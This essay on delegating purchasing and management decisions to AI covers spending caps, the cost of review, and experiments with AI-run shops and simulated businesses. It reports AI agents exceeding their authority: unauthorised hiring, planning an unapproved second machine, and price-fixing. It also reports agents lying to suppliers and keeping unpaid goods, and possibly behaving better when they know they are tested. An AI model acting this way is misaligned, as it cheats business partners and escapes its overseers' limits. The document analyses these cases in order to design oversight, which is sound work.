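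The system can then act within limits. For example, it might be allowed to place orders of up to $500 with approved suppliers, to a total of $10,000 a day. Separate software should enforce the limits, because a model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. With the daily cap, a fault that nobody notices for three days can waste at most $30,000.

Finally, the company widens or withdraws the system's authority according to thresholds it set in advance. If the true error rate is 4%, most batches of 1,000 orders will contain between 28 and 52 errors. If the company withdraws authority at 55 errors, it will do so needlessly for only about 1% of batches, and it will almost always catch a doubling of the error rate. Without a fixed threshold, managers who have already cut the purchasing staff may find reasons to excuse 60 errors. If the company raises the limit to $1,000, it should count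 errors on the larger orders separately.

### When review is worth its cost

Once a system approves purchases by itself, the company has to decide whether a person should still check each one. Suppose the system makes 1,000 approvals, 4% of them are wrong, and each error costs $2,000. Reviewing each approval costs $60. Reviewers catch half the errors but also reverse 1% of the correct approvals, and each wrong reversal also costs $2,000.

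| | No review | Review of every case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | $0 | $60,000 |
| System errors that remain | 40 × $2,000 = $80,000 | 20 × $2,000 = $40,000 |
| Correct approvals reversed | $0 | 9.6 × $2,000 = $19,200 |
| Total | $80,000 | $119,200 |

Reviewing everything makes the company $39,200 worse off. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, w the share of correct decisions they reverse, L the cost of an error and r the cost of a review, review pays only when

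L × (e × c − (1 − e) × w) > r.

The bracket here equals 0.0104, so review saves money only if an error costs more than about $5,770. If an error costs $2,000, the company should pay no more than $20.80 for a review. If a wrong reversal only delays a purchase and costs $200, the threshold falls to about $3,100 an error.

A rare, very large loss can change which option is cheaper. Suppose that in one of every ten batches of 1,000, the system also approves a forged invoice for $1 million. That adds an average of $100,000 per batch, so the total cost without review rises to $180,000. If reviewers catch half of the forgeries, the total with review is $169,200, and reviewing everything is now cheaper.

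The company may not know that it faces this risk, because three trial batches would contain no forged invoice 73% of the time. As a rule of thumb, after n cases without a loss, one can be 95% confident only that the loss happens less often than 3 times in n. Review becomes worth its cost at about one forgery in 12,800 approvals, so the company would need about 38,000 approvals without a forgery to rule out that rate.

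Reviewing only the dangerous cases is better still. If 20 purchases in each batch exceed $50,000, and every million-dollar forgery is among them, reviewing only those 20 lowers the total to about $131,000. Spending $1,000 on each of these reviews would lower it further, to about $109,000, if that raised the share of errors and forgeries caught to 90%.

A company can rely on these averages only if it could survive the loss from a forged payment. A company with $500,000 in the bank should not let a system approve million-dollar payments on its own, however rare forgeries are.

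### AI systems that have run businesses

A few experiments have delegated much more to AI than approving purchases. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's lunchroom. A version of Anthropic's model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

The shop lost money in the first phase. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and it sold metal cubes below cost. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius then announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days.

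In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they were built on the same model.

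Claudius could not make payments, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The improved results therefore support delegation within limits, not unsupervised operation. Claudius also achieved them with customers who were growing tired of tricking it. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters became the customers, an agent that started with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and was soon ruined, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

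Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since opened a full-size shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and given a Claude-based agent named Luna a $100,000 budget. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock and hired two people but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg article, the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Half of that would cover the rent of $7,500 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an account of a September visit when the shop had no customers. But new shops often lose money under human managers too, and the founders never expected this one to make much.

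#### Simulated businesses

Real shops are few, so researchers also use simulations, which they can repeat. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs' founders, each model ran one simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to restock the machine and tried to close the business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Models start with $500, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 after a simulated year.

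A model's bank balance alone does not show whether a simple rule would have done as well, so *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a fixed set of rules that ordered stock according to the previous 30 days' demand. Each model managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan.

| Manager | Average final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
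| Fixed rules | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules in all three of its runs, and no other model beat them in any run. However, all the runs used the same simulated world, so the ranking might change in another one.

The models showed little sign of learning on the job. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, though changing conditions may explain part of this. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send more of a product to four machines than the warehouse held. The software rejected the orders and the model corrected them, but it made the same mistake five days later. Managers should not assume that an AI agent will improve with experience, as they would expect a new employee to.

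A high average profit can also hide serious weaknesses. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

### Keeping within authority

A system can also make a profitable decision that it has no right to make, so an organisation has to test accuracy and compliance with limits separately. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the rate was below California's minimum wage. Claudius and its chief executive were also ready to agree a fixed price for onions months ahead, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts.

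More capable models have broken limits too. In a competitive version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. Inc. Russia reported that the model also planned to install a second vending machine, although it had permission to run only one. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

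Profit is a poor guide to this kind of reliability. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 but lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, while GPT-6 Astra earned slightly more without lying. The test may encourage misconduct, because models are told that only their final bank balance counts. As in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, a goal without stated limits leaves room for cheating.

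The models recognised they were in a simulation and might behave better in a real business. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can.

A new version of a model can behave better or worse than the one it replaces. Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part in it, while GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. An organisation should therefore put each new version through a silent trial before giving it the old version's authority.

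In that trial, testers can check whether the system exceeds its limits when doing so looks advantageous. For example, a supplier might offer a 20% discount on an order just above the spending limit while the manager who could approve it is away. Testers should count breaches separately from ordinary errors. A 4% error rate may be acceptable in choosing between suppliers, but a 4% breach rate on 5,000 orders a year would mean 200 breaches. Testers should also count how often the system refuses orders it is allowed to place, because it could avoid every breach by placing no orders.

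### Conditions for delegating

An organisation should meet all of the following conditions before it lets a system's decisions take effect, in addition to whatever the law requires.

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| A good record on the same class of decision | Success at one task may not carry over to another |
| Authority limited by amount and type of decision | A fault can then do only so much damage before someone notices |
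| A log of the inputs, model version and action | Investigators need it to find the cause of a mistake and who contributed to it |
| A named person who can stop the system | If several people share the job, each may wait for another to act |
| A route of appeal to a person | The people affected may know facts that the system lacks |
| Money or insurance to compensate victims | The system has nothing to pay with, and the victims did not choose to use it |

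The person who can stop the system must be free to do so without asking permission or fearing punishment for lost sales. The company should also rehearse stopping it. Otherwise, it may discover during an emergency that nobody knows which orders are already on their way.

Appeals reveal only some kinds of mistake. A supplier will probably complain if the system wrongly rejects its invoice, but will not complain if the system approves an inflated one. The company therefore also needs to audit a random sample of approvals.

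Andon Labs has met some of these conditions at its shop. Luna decided to fire an employee in August 2026, as Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. But Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and steps in when necessary, so no one's income depends on Luna's decisions alone. A company that delegated dismissals to save money on managers would have less reason to keep these protections.

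### Routine executive decisions and mergers

Some executive decisions could meet these conditions. For example, a retail chain's head of pricing may approve thousands of price changes a year. Each is small and easy to reverse, and sales figures follow within days. The seniority of the person who makes a decision is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine could take it over.

A merger fails the test at the start, because a company that makes one large acquisition every few years cannot build a record of similar decisions. There are no small mergers of the same kind on which to try the system first, and the company cannot undo the purchase of a competitor.

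The directors have no track record either, so nobody can justify leaving the decision with the board by claiming that directors are more accurate. But when nobody can show whether the directors or the AI system would judge better, the board should decide, because shareholders can question directors, remove them and sometimes sue them.

Forecasts about other companies' mergers could provide a partial track record for an AI system. The system might forecast which of 300 newly announced takeovers will lead to a large write-down within three years. The results would show whether it can pick out bad deals, but not whether it understands the finances of the company using it or what else that company could do with the money.

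The board can still delegate parts of the work. A system with a good record of forecasting quarterly sales could forecast the competitor's sales, and another could search the competitor's contracts for clauses that let customers leave after a takeover. The board can also make the decision easier to reverse, for instance by first buying 20% of the competitor with an option to buy the rest.

### Loss of skill

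Once people hand over a type of decision, they get less practice at making it. The pilots of Air France flight 447 lost skill this way, and office workers can too, though more slowly.

Suppose five buyers each approve 2,000 purchases a year, and a system then takes over 98% of the approvals. Each buyer is left with 40 purchases. These are likely to be the hardest ones, and the buyers no longer see enough ordinary purchases to notice what is unusual about them. New recruits are worse off, because they never handle the simple cases that the current buyers learned from.

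Some loss of skill does no harm, since few companies need accountants who can add long columns of figures by hand. The loss matters when people still need the skill to review the system's work, handle its exceptions or take over when it stops. A company that keeps only one of the five buyers has nobody to approve the other 8,000 purchases if it withdraws the system's authority. Managers who know this will hesitate to do so even when errors pass the threshold.

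The company can preserve the skill by sending a random 5% of purchases to people, who decide without seeing the system's answer. If the company makes 10,000 purchases a year and each human decision costs $60, this costs $30,000 a year. The company can also use the sample to track how well its people perform, so it will notice if they or the system get worse. But 500 purchases are enough to keep only one or two buyers in regular practice, so the company also has to work out how quickly it could train or hire more.
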